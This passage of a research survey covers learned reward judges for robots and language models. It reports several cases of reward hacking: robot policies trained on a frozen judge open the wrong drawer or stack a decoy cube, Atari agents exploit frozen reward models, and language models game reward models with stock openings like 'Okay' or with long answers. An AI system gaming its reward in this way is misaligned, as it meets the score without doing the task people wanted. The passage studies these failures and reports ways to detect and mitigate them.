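Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore created examples of failure for *RoboReward* from successful ones. They kept the video and changed the instruction, much as Żołna and colleagues did in BabyAI. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, since the robot did move the pepper, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

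The wrong instructions in BabyAI were random, but here a language model writes them to suit the scene, and many are near misses. A vision-language model then checks each new label against the video and discards any that don't fit. This should remove most instructions that the robot fulfilled by accident, although it relies on one pretrained model to correct another's errors.

The researchers also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction, which gave them examples of unfinished work. Every episode has a grade from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose grades because, in simulation, a policy trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse than one trained on learned grades.

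They added RoboArena, a set of human-scored robot trials that includes many real failures. This gave 45,072 graded episodes, which they used to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

The next table shows how the manufactured failures affected the smaller version's average error in grades on 2,831 test episodes that people had checked.

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena episodes |
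|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The manufactured failures greatly reduced the overall error but made almost no difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and conclude that a general judge needs the manufactured failures. That may be right, but outside RoboArena every failure in the test was also made by relabelling or shortening a success, which favours a model trained on such failures. The test therefore can't show whether training on them helps a model judge the failures that other robots actually produce.

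### A model's grades against a person's

The more practical test is whether a robot can learn from the judge. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm, starting from a partly competent policy, for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks that were not in the judge's training data. In one version, a person gave a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. In the others, the reward came from the larger RoboReward model or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

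| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The robot improved from 1 success in 20 trials to 10 without anyone supplying a picture of the monkey on the towel. The person's rewards led to 15, but a difference of five successes in 20 trials could be chance, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. RoboReward's lead over the Google model is more convincing, especially because it appeared on both tasks.

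### Learning from attempts that nobody can grade

RoboReward grades whole episodes. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted to score every frame, so that a robot could get credit for partial progress. The frames of a demonstration are easy to label. If the video has T frames, frame t gets a progress score of t/T, so the sixth of eight frames gets 0.75. This formula doesn't work for a failed attempt. A robot that carries a marker to the pen holder and drops it has made progress and then lost it, and somebody would have to judge its progress at every frame.

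They avoided this by comparing attempts. Even if nobody can say how far a failed attempt got, a successful attempt at the same task is better. Their dataset has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, and the training program draws three kinds of pair from it:

- a success and a failure at the same instruction, or two attempts with different progress scores
- attempts at two different instructions, where the one that matches the stated instruction is better and the other gets a progress score of 0 throughout
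- a normal video and a version that runs partly backwards, which imitates a robot undoing its own work

The model, also a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, outputs progress and the probability of success for each frame. If it receives two videos, it also outputs which one is better. Its loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The success labels also included false negatives. Only the last frame of a demonstration counts as a success, but in some datasets the operator kept recording after finishing the task, so the frames between completion and the last frame are wrongly labeled "not finished". Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source to work out when the task ended.

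To test how much comparisons and failures contributed, the researchers trained three versions and used them to score recordings from scenes outside the training data. The ranking column shows how well the final scores order failed, mediocre and successful attempts, from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (perfect).

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
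|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions gave steadily rising scores to successful videos, but they differed greatly in how well they recognised failures. A developer who checked only the scores on successful videos would have missed this difference.

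On a real arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised success on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, the same policy reached 55%. According to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's brought no improvement. Neither comparison included a human judge, so they don't show how much better one would have done.

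### Failures from the robot's own policy

Even a million recordings can leave out the ways a particular robot fails. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper one millimetre out of place, where the picture looks almost perfect but the grasp fails.

In one test, models judged which of two pictures showed more progress on eight simulated kitchen tasks. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A smaller model fine-tuned on a policy's own attempts was right 93.6% of the time. Its training data came from running the policy several times from each starting arrangement until there was both a success and a failure, then pairing pictures taken at the same moment in each. A person only had to label whether each attempt succeeded.

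A version trained only on successes reached 88.6%, nearly as high, but many of the test pairs compared earlier and later moments of a successful attempt. On pairs of a success and a failure, leaving the failures out of training cut accuracy by 26%. So AGILE's reason for using the agent's own failures still applies to a model with billions of parameters and extensive pretraining.

The labels are rough, though. Two attempts from the same start look nearly identical for the first second or so, before anything has gone wrong, but the training data still marks one picture as better. A model could score perfectly on such pairs only by using some irrelevant difference.

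Sudhakar and colleagues used their model to choose between actions, not to train the policy. The policy proposes several action sequences, a video model predicts how each would end, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted result wins the most comparisons. This improved success on real tasks by an average of 11%.

### Four kinds of failure that look like success

In their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators, including RoboReward, Robometer and general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They argue that the usual tests are too easy. In most successful recordings, the arm moves purposefully, objects end up somewhere new and time passes, so an evaluator can score well by responding to any of these.

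Their benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that robots really make. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when it lost that condition again. Four sets of videos separate doing the task from looking as if one is doing it:

- **Motion without effect.** A robot sweeps a rag across the table and the stain stays, or it presses a switch that doesn't flip. An attempt that achieves the effect should score higher.
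- **Wrong object or destination.** The robot picks up a product smoothly and releases it into the wrong basket. The judge can reject this only by comparing the result with the instruction.
- **An achievement later lost.** A robot shelves a book and then knocks the whole shelf off the table. The score should fall when the shelf does.
- **A hidden view.** A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the front of the drawer. The judge should report that it can't tell.

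The first three kinds are rare in ordinary recordings, so a random test set would contain few of them. They also resemble the tricks people worry about with tidying robots. A robot that wipes without cleaning or puts things in the wrong cupboard looks convincing on video.

### Good final scores, poor running scores

The top judges are fairly good at identifying the best attempt. In 28 tasks, the attempts differed in how much the robot completed. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks. Flora-Rewarder, a model specialised for judging robots, did so in 75%, and a random choice would be right in 44%.

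Recordings can also be filtered by their final scores. Fully completed attempts made up 47% of all recordings, but 93% of the top-scoring tenth with RoboReward and 100% with Robometer.

Liang, Lin and colleagues also looked at 34 failures in which the robot moved without effect or broke a constraint. They counted how many got a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised judge. Some judges are therefore hard to fool with these failures, at least when no robot is being trained on their scores.

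Following an attempt as it unfolds is much harder. The researchers sampled one frame per second and kept the 17,381 steps at which the robot gained or lost progress. It lost progress at 1,702 of them. Recall is the share of these losses at which the judge's score fell. Precision is the share of the judge's falls that were real losses. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

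| Judge | Ranking of final results | Precision on losses | Recall on losses | F1 on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score from a single camera, 0.37. When the score it gave the robot fell, the robot had usually lost progress, but the model missed three quarters of the losses. The specialised judges mostly raised many false alarms instead. RoboReward's score hardly moved, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register small changes.

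How a model is prompted also affects its results. The general-purpose models in the table received the whole sequence of frames at once. When GPT-6.1 Sol instead received only two neighbouring frames and had to choose the better one, its recall rose to 0.36 but its precision fell to 0.33.

The F1 scores probably understate how well the judges would work for a goal-state reward. The benchmark's labels give the robot some credit during an attempt and remove it if the attempt fails, for example when a grasp slips. About half of the losses of credit happen this way. If a judge gives no credit until the book is on the shelf, its score doesn't change when an attempt fails, and the test counts that as a miss. But AGILE's reward depends only on whether the current state is a goal state, so the unchanged score is correct for that purpose.

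Only 66 of the 1,702 losses involved the robot losing something it had already achieved. Robometer's score fell at 55% of these, and RoboReward's fell at none. VLAC-Cut caught only 15%, although it had the best overall F1 among the specialised single-camera judges. These percentages are rough because all 66 losses came from seven attempts.

The general-purpose models were much better at noticing dropped objects than objects put in the wrong place. When they received whole sequences, their scores fell at no more than 6% of the 54 losses that followed a misplaced object. A falling object looks like a setback in any task, but a viewer needs the instruction to tell that a product is in the wrong basket. None of the specialised judges caught more than half of the misplacements.

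### Scores that follow the clock

The benchmark included a fake judge that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time. It scored a perfect 1.00 on a popular measure, the correlation between a judge's scores and time in successful videos. RoboReward scored 0.81, even though it missed almost every loss.

Training can encourage this. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge only on successful recordings, treating later frames as further along. In the benchmark, their progress model's output didn't change at 73% of the steps, yet the same kind of reward had improved a policy in their own simulated experiments. A robot that already does roughly the right thing can benefit from a crude signal, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the judge can recognise success.

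Robometer is trained on failures and comparisons, but its scores still partly track elapsed time. They matched elapsed time better than actual progress in 75% of attempts that went backwards at some point or ended unfinished.

### When the camera can't settle it

None of the 27 evaluators could report that it didn't have enough evidence. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested this with 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task. When prompted to compare neighbouring frames, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress at 55–99% of the steps.

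The instructions partly explain this, because they required the models to choose between "closer" and "further" and explicitly ruled out abstaining. The result therefore shows that current judging set-ups don't let models abstain, but not that models would fail to do so if given the option. When the same models scored whole sequences, their scores stayed almost constant on these videos, which is about the best they could do without a way to abstain.

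A missing view can also cause false negatives. In the bottle-opener video, the robot succeeded, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera. More cameras help some judges. On a subset of videos with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for detecting losses rose from 0.35 to 0.51.

Even people often can't tell from a video whether a robot succeeded. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labeled 200 robot videos from public datasets and found 65 too ambiguous to count as a success or a failure. A model that must answer yes or no will get some of these wrong, however good it is. If its answers are used as rewards to train a robot, some of those rewards will be wrong too.

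### What examples are for now

An example of the finished result can still help a pretrained judge. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, used an ordinary vision-language model to decide whether a simulated robot had closed a tap. It was right 42% of the time without reference images and 100% with them. This is only one task, but the model had presumably learned what a tap is and not how this particular tap looks when closed. Reference images provide that information without further training.

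The judge was also reliable only when the robot's arm was in a similar position to the arm in the example. When the arm was far from that position, the judge recognised 20% of successes. Liu and colleagues therefore have the judge examine only the frame from each attempt that looks most like the example. They use a video model to generate a suitable example for each starting arrangement, which requires a few expert videos of the task.

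Training on many examples from one setting doesn't necessarily help in another. Chen fine-tuned a judge on 52,598 episodes. Its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on a type of robot that was in the training data, but fell from 79.4% to 78.2% on robots and laboratories that weren't. The judge seems to have learned more about particular cameras and robots than about success in general.

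For a vague instruction, pretraining supplies much of what AGILE had to learn from examples. Developers don't need to provide thousands of tidy rooms to teach a model what a bed or a shelf is. Examples of failures that look like success, such as the room with everything under the duvet, are still hard to replace. Successful recordings are plentiful, and developers can create obvious failures by pairing recordings with the wrong instructions. But the most useful near misses depend on the task and on how the robot tends to behave, so somebody has to find and label them.

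Examples of success still matter where people disagree about what counts as success. Annotators could write down the success conditions for every task in the benchmark, so it doesn't test whether a judge can apply one household's idea of tidy. To do that, a pretrained judge would probably need examples from the user, as TidyBot's language model did.

Pretraining also doesn't reliably teach a model the conditions that people leave unstated. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out that they didn't train Robometer to recognise dangerous states, and that it has no information about contact forces or how firm a grip is until something visibly goes wrong. They suggest adding a separate output for safety, which would need its own labelled examples.

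How accurate a judge must be depends on its use. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts requires only a correct ranking, and the best judges already provide a good one. Training a policy requires a more accurate judge, as Liang, Lin and colleagues stress, because the policy will learn to produce the failures that the judge scores as successes.

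## A robot trained against a fixed reward model: the wrong-drawer experiment

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open a drawer and measured how much harm a judge's mistakes can do. They are not the group behind HIL-SERL. Training made the robot better at the task, but also made it open the wrong drawer much more often.

### One task, two rewards

The robot faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and its instruction is "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-drawer failure if it doesn't succeed and the robot pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. In most other failures, the robot achieves very little. The simulator measures the drawers directly, so nobody has to judge the results from a video.

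The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained to copy demonstrations. A diffusion policy begins with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

Luo and colleagues then trained the robot further by reinforcement learning, using a frozen Robometer as the reward model. After each attempt, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success was the reward. Each run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

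The control runs differed only in the reward, which measured true task completion as how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Luo and colleagues did five runs with each reward and tested all the policies from the same 512 starting conditions.

They also built a real copy of the cabinet and ran three policies of each kind on a physical arm, without further training. The table gives percentages of attempts, with 120 attempts per row on the real arm.

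| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Three more runs with each reward gave the same pattern. Each of the eight Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures by more than any of the eight control runs did.

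On the real arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 29 attempts, up from 10, and the right one in 21, up from 13. The rise in successes is too small to rule out chance, but the rise in wrong-drawer failures is clear.

Three runs with RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer therefore shares the weakness that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had found in RoboReward.

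### Why the usual checks passed

Developers normally check that the robot's success rate rises during training, which it did here. They also commonly check whether the reward model separates successes from failures. The standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Robometer, this probability was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, which looks good.

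But this figure averages over two very different kinds of failure. Against failures in which neither drawer opened much, Robometer's figure was 0.914. Against wrong-drawer failures it was 0.539, barely better than chance. Of the 424 failures, only 72 were wrong-drawer failures, so they had little effect on the average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

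Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer apparently detects that a drawer has been opened, but not whether it is the drawer in the instruction.

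### How training reweights what the robot already does

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes, at 0.61 on average against 0.64. Training still made these failures more common because they mostly replaced other failures, which scored far lower.

A standard result about reinforcement learning makes this precise. Suppose training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

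where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different behaviours have changed. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small β lets it chase the reward. The best policy then gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

This example uses the real starting rates of 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% other failures. It uses invented rewards of 0.7 for each success, 0.65 for each wrong-drawer failure and 0.1 for each other failure, with β set to 0.5.

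| Outcome | Starting rate | exp(reward / 0.5) | Product | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 4.06 | 69.7 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1 | 3.67 | 51.7 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 1.22 | 83.9 | 41% |

Success doubles, and wrong-drawer failures nearly double. When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. That average is 0.28 here, well below 0.65.

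With stronger training, small differences between the highest rewards begin to matter. At β = 0.02, success in this example rises to 94% and wrong-drawer failures fall to 6%. But if a wrong-drawer failure earned 0.75 instead of 0.65, the same β would give 9% success and 91% wrong-drawer failures. That flawed reward would still raise success to 32% at β = 0.5, so an early improvement wouldn't reveal the problem.

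This collapse happened in a more restricted experiment, in which Luo and colleagues kept the policy network fixed and trained only the choice of which of 24 sets of random numbers it started from. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The formula only approximates the main experiment, because training the whole network can also produce new behaviour, but it still works quite well. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 recorded attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Across the eight Robometer runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2.

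When a second starting policy was tested on a different drawer layout, most of the new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Over five Robometer runs, 302 of these other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

### Predicting the mistake before training

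Luo and colleagues made the drawer calculation after the experiment, but they also used the rule to predict results in advance. In a second task, a simulated robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and half of its demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked. When this policy stacks the wrong cube, it does so instead of stacking the right one, so the useful comparison is between the scores of those two outcomes.

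When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one particular position, whichever cube it was. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer's scores would increase wrong stacks, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the true result instead reduced it to zero.

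They predicted no such increase when they swapped the two cubes, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. With the same judge and instruction, the robot therefore learned to stack the right cube or the wrong one depending on where the cubes stood. Their prediction also held for a third arrangement, which had both a near-red and a blue decoy in training.

This gives developers a simple check. They run the starting policy, label each attempt, and find the average reward for wrong-object failures. If that average is higher than the average for the attempts those failures could replace, training will probably make the failures more common. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies with full training, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions beforehand.

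It would also have given a warning on the real robot. In videos of the starting policy on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

The check requires someone to know which failures to label, or to find them by looking through the highest-scoring attempts. That is easy for a cabinet of drawers but much harder for "tidy the room".

### Putting the other drawers back

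Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without labelling any attempts. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the eight frames and gives them to Robometer. If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new frames show it closed, so opening it adds no reward.

This repair lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures among the starting policy's attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8% instead of 24.2%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot no longer stacked the decoy, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

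Redrawing the frames without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the robot much worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them.

The repair needs a simulator and an instruction that names the relevant objects. "Tidy the room" names none of the things to be tidied, so putting every unnamed object back would undo the tidying. Putting objects back could also hide damage. If the robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new pictures would show the vase standing where it was before.

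### Would adversarial training have prevented it?

Robometer stayed the same while the policy changed. AGILE updates its reward model with the agent's own states, which is meant to prevent this kind of exploitation. Nobody has tested AGILE on the drawer task, so we don't know whether it would have worked there.

As with the clumps of blocks in GridLU, AGILE would store every state with only the upper drawer open as a failure at "open the middle drawer". The examples would all show the middle drawer open, so the reward model could lower its loss by learning to tell the drawers apart.

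The case against it is AGILE's filter, which at its best setting in GridLU discards the top-scoring 75% of the agent's states and uses the rest as negatives. In the drawer experiment, successes and wrong-drawer failures together made up 31% of attempts before training and 52% after it. If a reward model scored both above the other failures, as Robometer mostly did, the filter would discard them all. The model would then learn only to reject attempts in which hardly anything happened.

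Counting whole attempts probably understates the problem, because AGILE stores states from throughout an episode. The robot spends much of each attempt reaching for a handle, so wrong-drawer states would be an even smaller share of the buffer. Bahdanau and colleagues warned that a strict filter might remove informative negatives like these.

A weaker filter should help. The starting policy failed in 83% of its 512 attempts. If the filter discarded only the top 17%, or 88 attempts, and the reward model couldn't tell the 88 successes from the 72 wrong-drawer failures, an average of about 32 wrong-drawer failures would remain as negatives, along with about 40 successes. The examples would counteract the wrong labels on those successes, so training would push the model to learn the difference.

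GridLU provides some evidence that an agent can succeed despite the filter. Each episode of the relations task included an irrelevant block that the agent could have moved by mistake, yet it succeeded 99.5% of the time with the strict filter. But the reward model had learned from examples covering all the colours and shapes, and the pictures were very simple, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a camera and a reward model that already confuses the drawers.

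The most direct way around the filter is to supply difficult negatives deliberately. A picture of an open upper drawer and a closed middle drawer, for example, is a certain failure for the instruction "open the middle drawer". Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on examples like this, in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates them by editing scenes to replace the object the robot is reaching for while keeping the robot's pose. Johannsmeier and Narang collected theirs by hand for the insertion tasks, including pictures of a memory module touching the wrong slot, and then froze the classifier.

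### Evidence from labelled mistakes

Luo and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to using the agent's own errors as negative examples. They trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts, 91 of them successful, and then kept it frozen. Most of the attempts came from policies in earlier development work, including some trained on learned rewards. The simulator labelled every attempt correctly.

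Training the second policy with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Training the same policy with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two rewards worked about as well as using the classifier alone.

The experiment supports including a policy's mistakes in the training data. It doesn't support AGILE's way of labelling them, because the simulator provided the true success labels, while AGILE's labels are guesses. It also shows that a frozen reward model can work if its examples cover the failures that matter. A pretrained judge may benefit from failure examples without retraining. In *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need data on bad behaviour, showing a judge videos of failures labelled with a reward for each moment improved its accuracy by about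 10%, even on the hardest tasks.

### Frozen and continually updated rewards

The best-known comparison of frozen and updated reward models is the Atari experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on a reward model that learned from comparisons between short clips of play, and they gave the model new comparisons as the agents improved. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Leike and colleagues reproduced the experiment in their research proposal.

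In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent exploited the frozen reward model and did much worse. Freezing the model didn't significantly improve play in any of the games. With continued updates, exploitation sometimes appeared but didn't persist.

However, the Atari updates used correct information. An annotator, usually a program with access to the game's true score, compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips. When the agent began to exploit an error in the reward model, some clips would show this and the annotator would rate them lower. AGILE's updates include no such judgement. The Atari result is therefore good evidence for continuing to label the agent's behaviour, but weaker evidence for updating a reward model without labels.

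It also bears on the proposal to reuse AGILE's reward model for new policies. Bahdanau and colleagues' test with immovable red squares was less demanding than the Atari test, because they continued training a policy that could already do the task.

Updating a reward model once may not be enough either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a language model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). The reward kept rising, but the quality of the replies, measured by a separate benchmark, rose and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

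Baldo and colleagues collected the habits that the language model had picked up and made about 15,000 new pairs in which a good reply was preferred to one that showed a habit. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on test data rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the language model exploited the new reward model too, mostly in new ways.

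Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model checks a sample of scored replies for undesirable habits that seem to earn high scores, and can add a penalty for one. A third model checks every reply for the penalised habits. Near the end of training, the benchmark score was 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 with the reward model alone. A habit has to appear in several replies before the method can find it, so the correction comes late. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as before until a penalty explicitly covered them.

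Dynalize looks for mistakes among the replies that the reward model scores above average, because training reinforces those replies. AGILE's filter removes the highest-scoring states from the negatives to protect real successes. A system that does both needs a way to tell a success from a convincing failure. For example, Singh and colleagues had a person look at the highest-scoring states for their robot arm.

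## Language models trained on example answers instead of a grading rule

People can recognise a good poem or a tidy room, but nobody can write a program that scores either one. Researchers have therefore applied AGILE's design to text. The prompt is the instruction, a good answer is the example goal state, and the language model that writes the answers is the policy. A second network, which different papers call a discriminator, a critic or a judge, learns to tell the example answers from the policy's answers, and its output is the policy's reward.

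The simplest alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each word of an example answer from the words before it. It is the text equivalent of copying demonstrations. During training the model continues an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, while most collections of good answers contain no reasoning. An adversarial reward scores only the finished answer, so the model can learn by trial and error what reasoning leads to good answers.

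### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small "student" models on the answers that GPT-5-Chat, the "teacher", gave to 200,000 prompts. Their method, GAD, has a discriminator that receives a prompt and one answer and outputs a score, D. It learns by minimising

L = −log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

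where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the student's answer scores 2 points higher.

The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive:

advantage = (D − average D of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

This is GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Only differences between scores within the group matter, so lowering all eight of the student's scores equally has no effect. In AGILE, by contrast, the agent can lose its whole reward when the reward model's output falls below 0.5.

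Successes labelled as failures still distort the scores, though. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the ideal score under this loss is

D = log( teacher's probability of the answer / its probability among the negatives ) + a constant for the prompt

Suppose the teacher opens half of its stories with dialogue and half with description, while the student, whose answers are the negative examples, opens 90% with dialogue and 10% with description. Without the constant term, dialogue scores log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and description scores log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, however good the stories are. The student therefore learns to open with description more often, until its proportions match the teacher's.

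Dividing by the standard deviation can also give differences that may be noise as much influence as real ones. For example, scores of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 give the same advantages as scores of 3, 2 and 1. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found that throughout GAD's training, about 15% of groups had a spread in scores below 0.25. The paper's own method kept that share below 2%.

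To keep the two networks balanced, Ye and colleagues first fine-tune the student for one pass through the teacher's answers and train the discriminator alongside it. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than one trained by plain fine-tuning.

After about 300 steps with a frozen discriminator, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than the teacher's. Training stayed stable when the discriminator continued to be updated. This is better evidence for AGILE's way of updating than the Atari experiment was, because nobody judged the student's answers here and the discriminator received them only as negatives.

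For testing, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt and scored the student's answer against it. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On Dolly, a set of prompts from a different source, fine-tuning lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

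Part of this advantage may come from length, since language models that judge text are known to favour long answers. GAD's answers averaged 439 tokens on the main test, compared with 319 for the fine-tuned student and 329 for the teacher. The fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did, but it scored lower. It had apparently learned the teacher's wording better than the qualities that made the answers good.

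### A critic that compares two answers

GAD's discriminator scores one answer at a time. In RARO, the critic receives a question with both an expert's answer and the writer's, without being told which is which. It reasons in writing and then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model to play both roles, with these rewards:

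| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the writer's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is 80% sure has an expected reward of 0.8 for naming an answer, so it should name one. If it is only 52% sure, declaring a tie has a higher expected reward. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the writer's reward would be random. In one training run on mathematics, the critic's rate of declaring ties settled at about 70%.

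Half of the critic's training cases come from a store of the writer's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the writer began to cycle through old tricks that the critic no longer detected, and eventually the critic output a tie every time. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4% for their smallest model. Removing the critic's written reasoning instead lowered accuracy to 35.9%.

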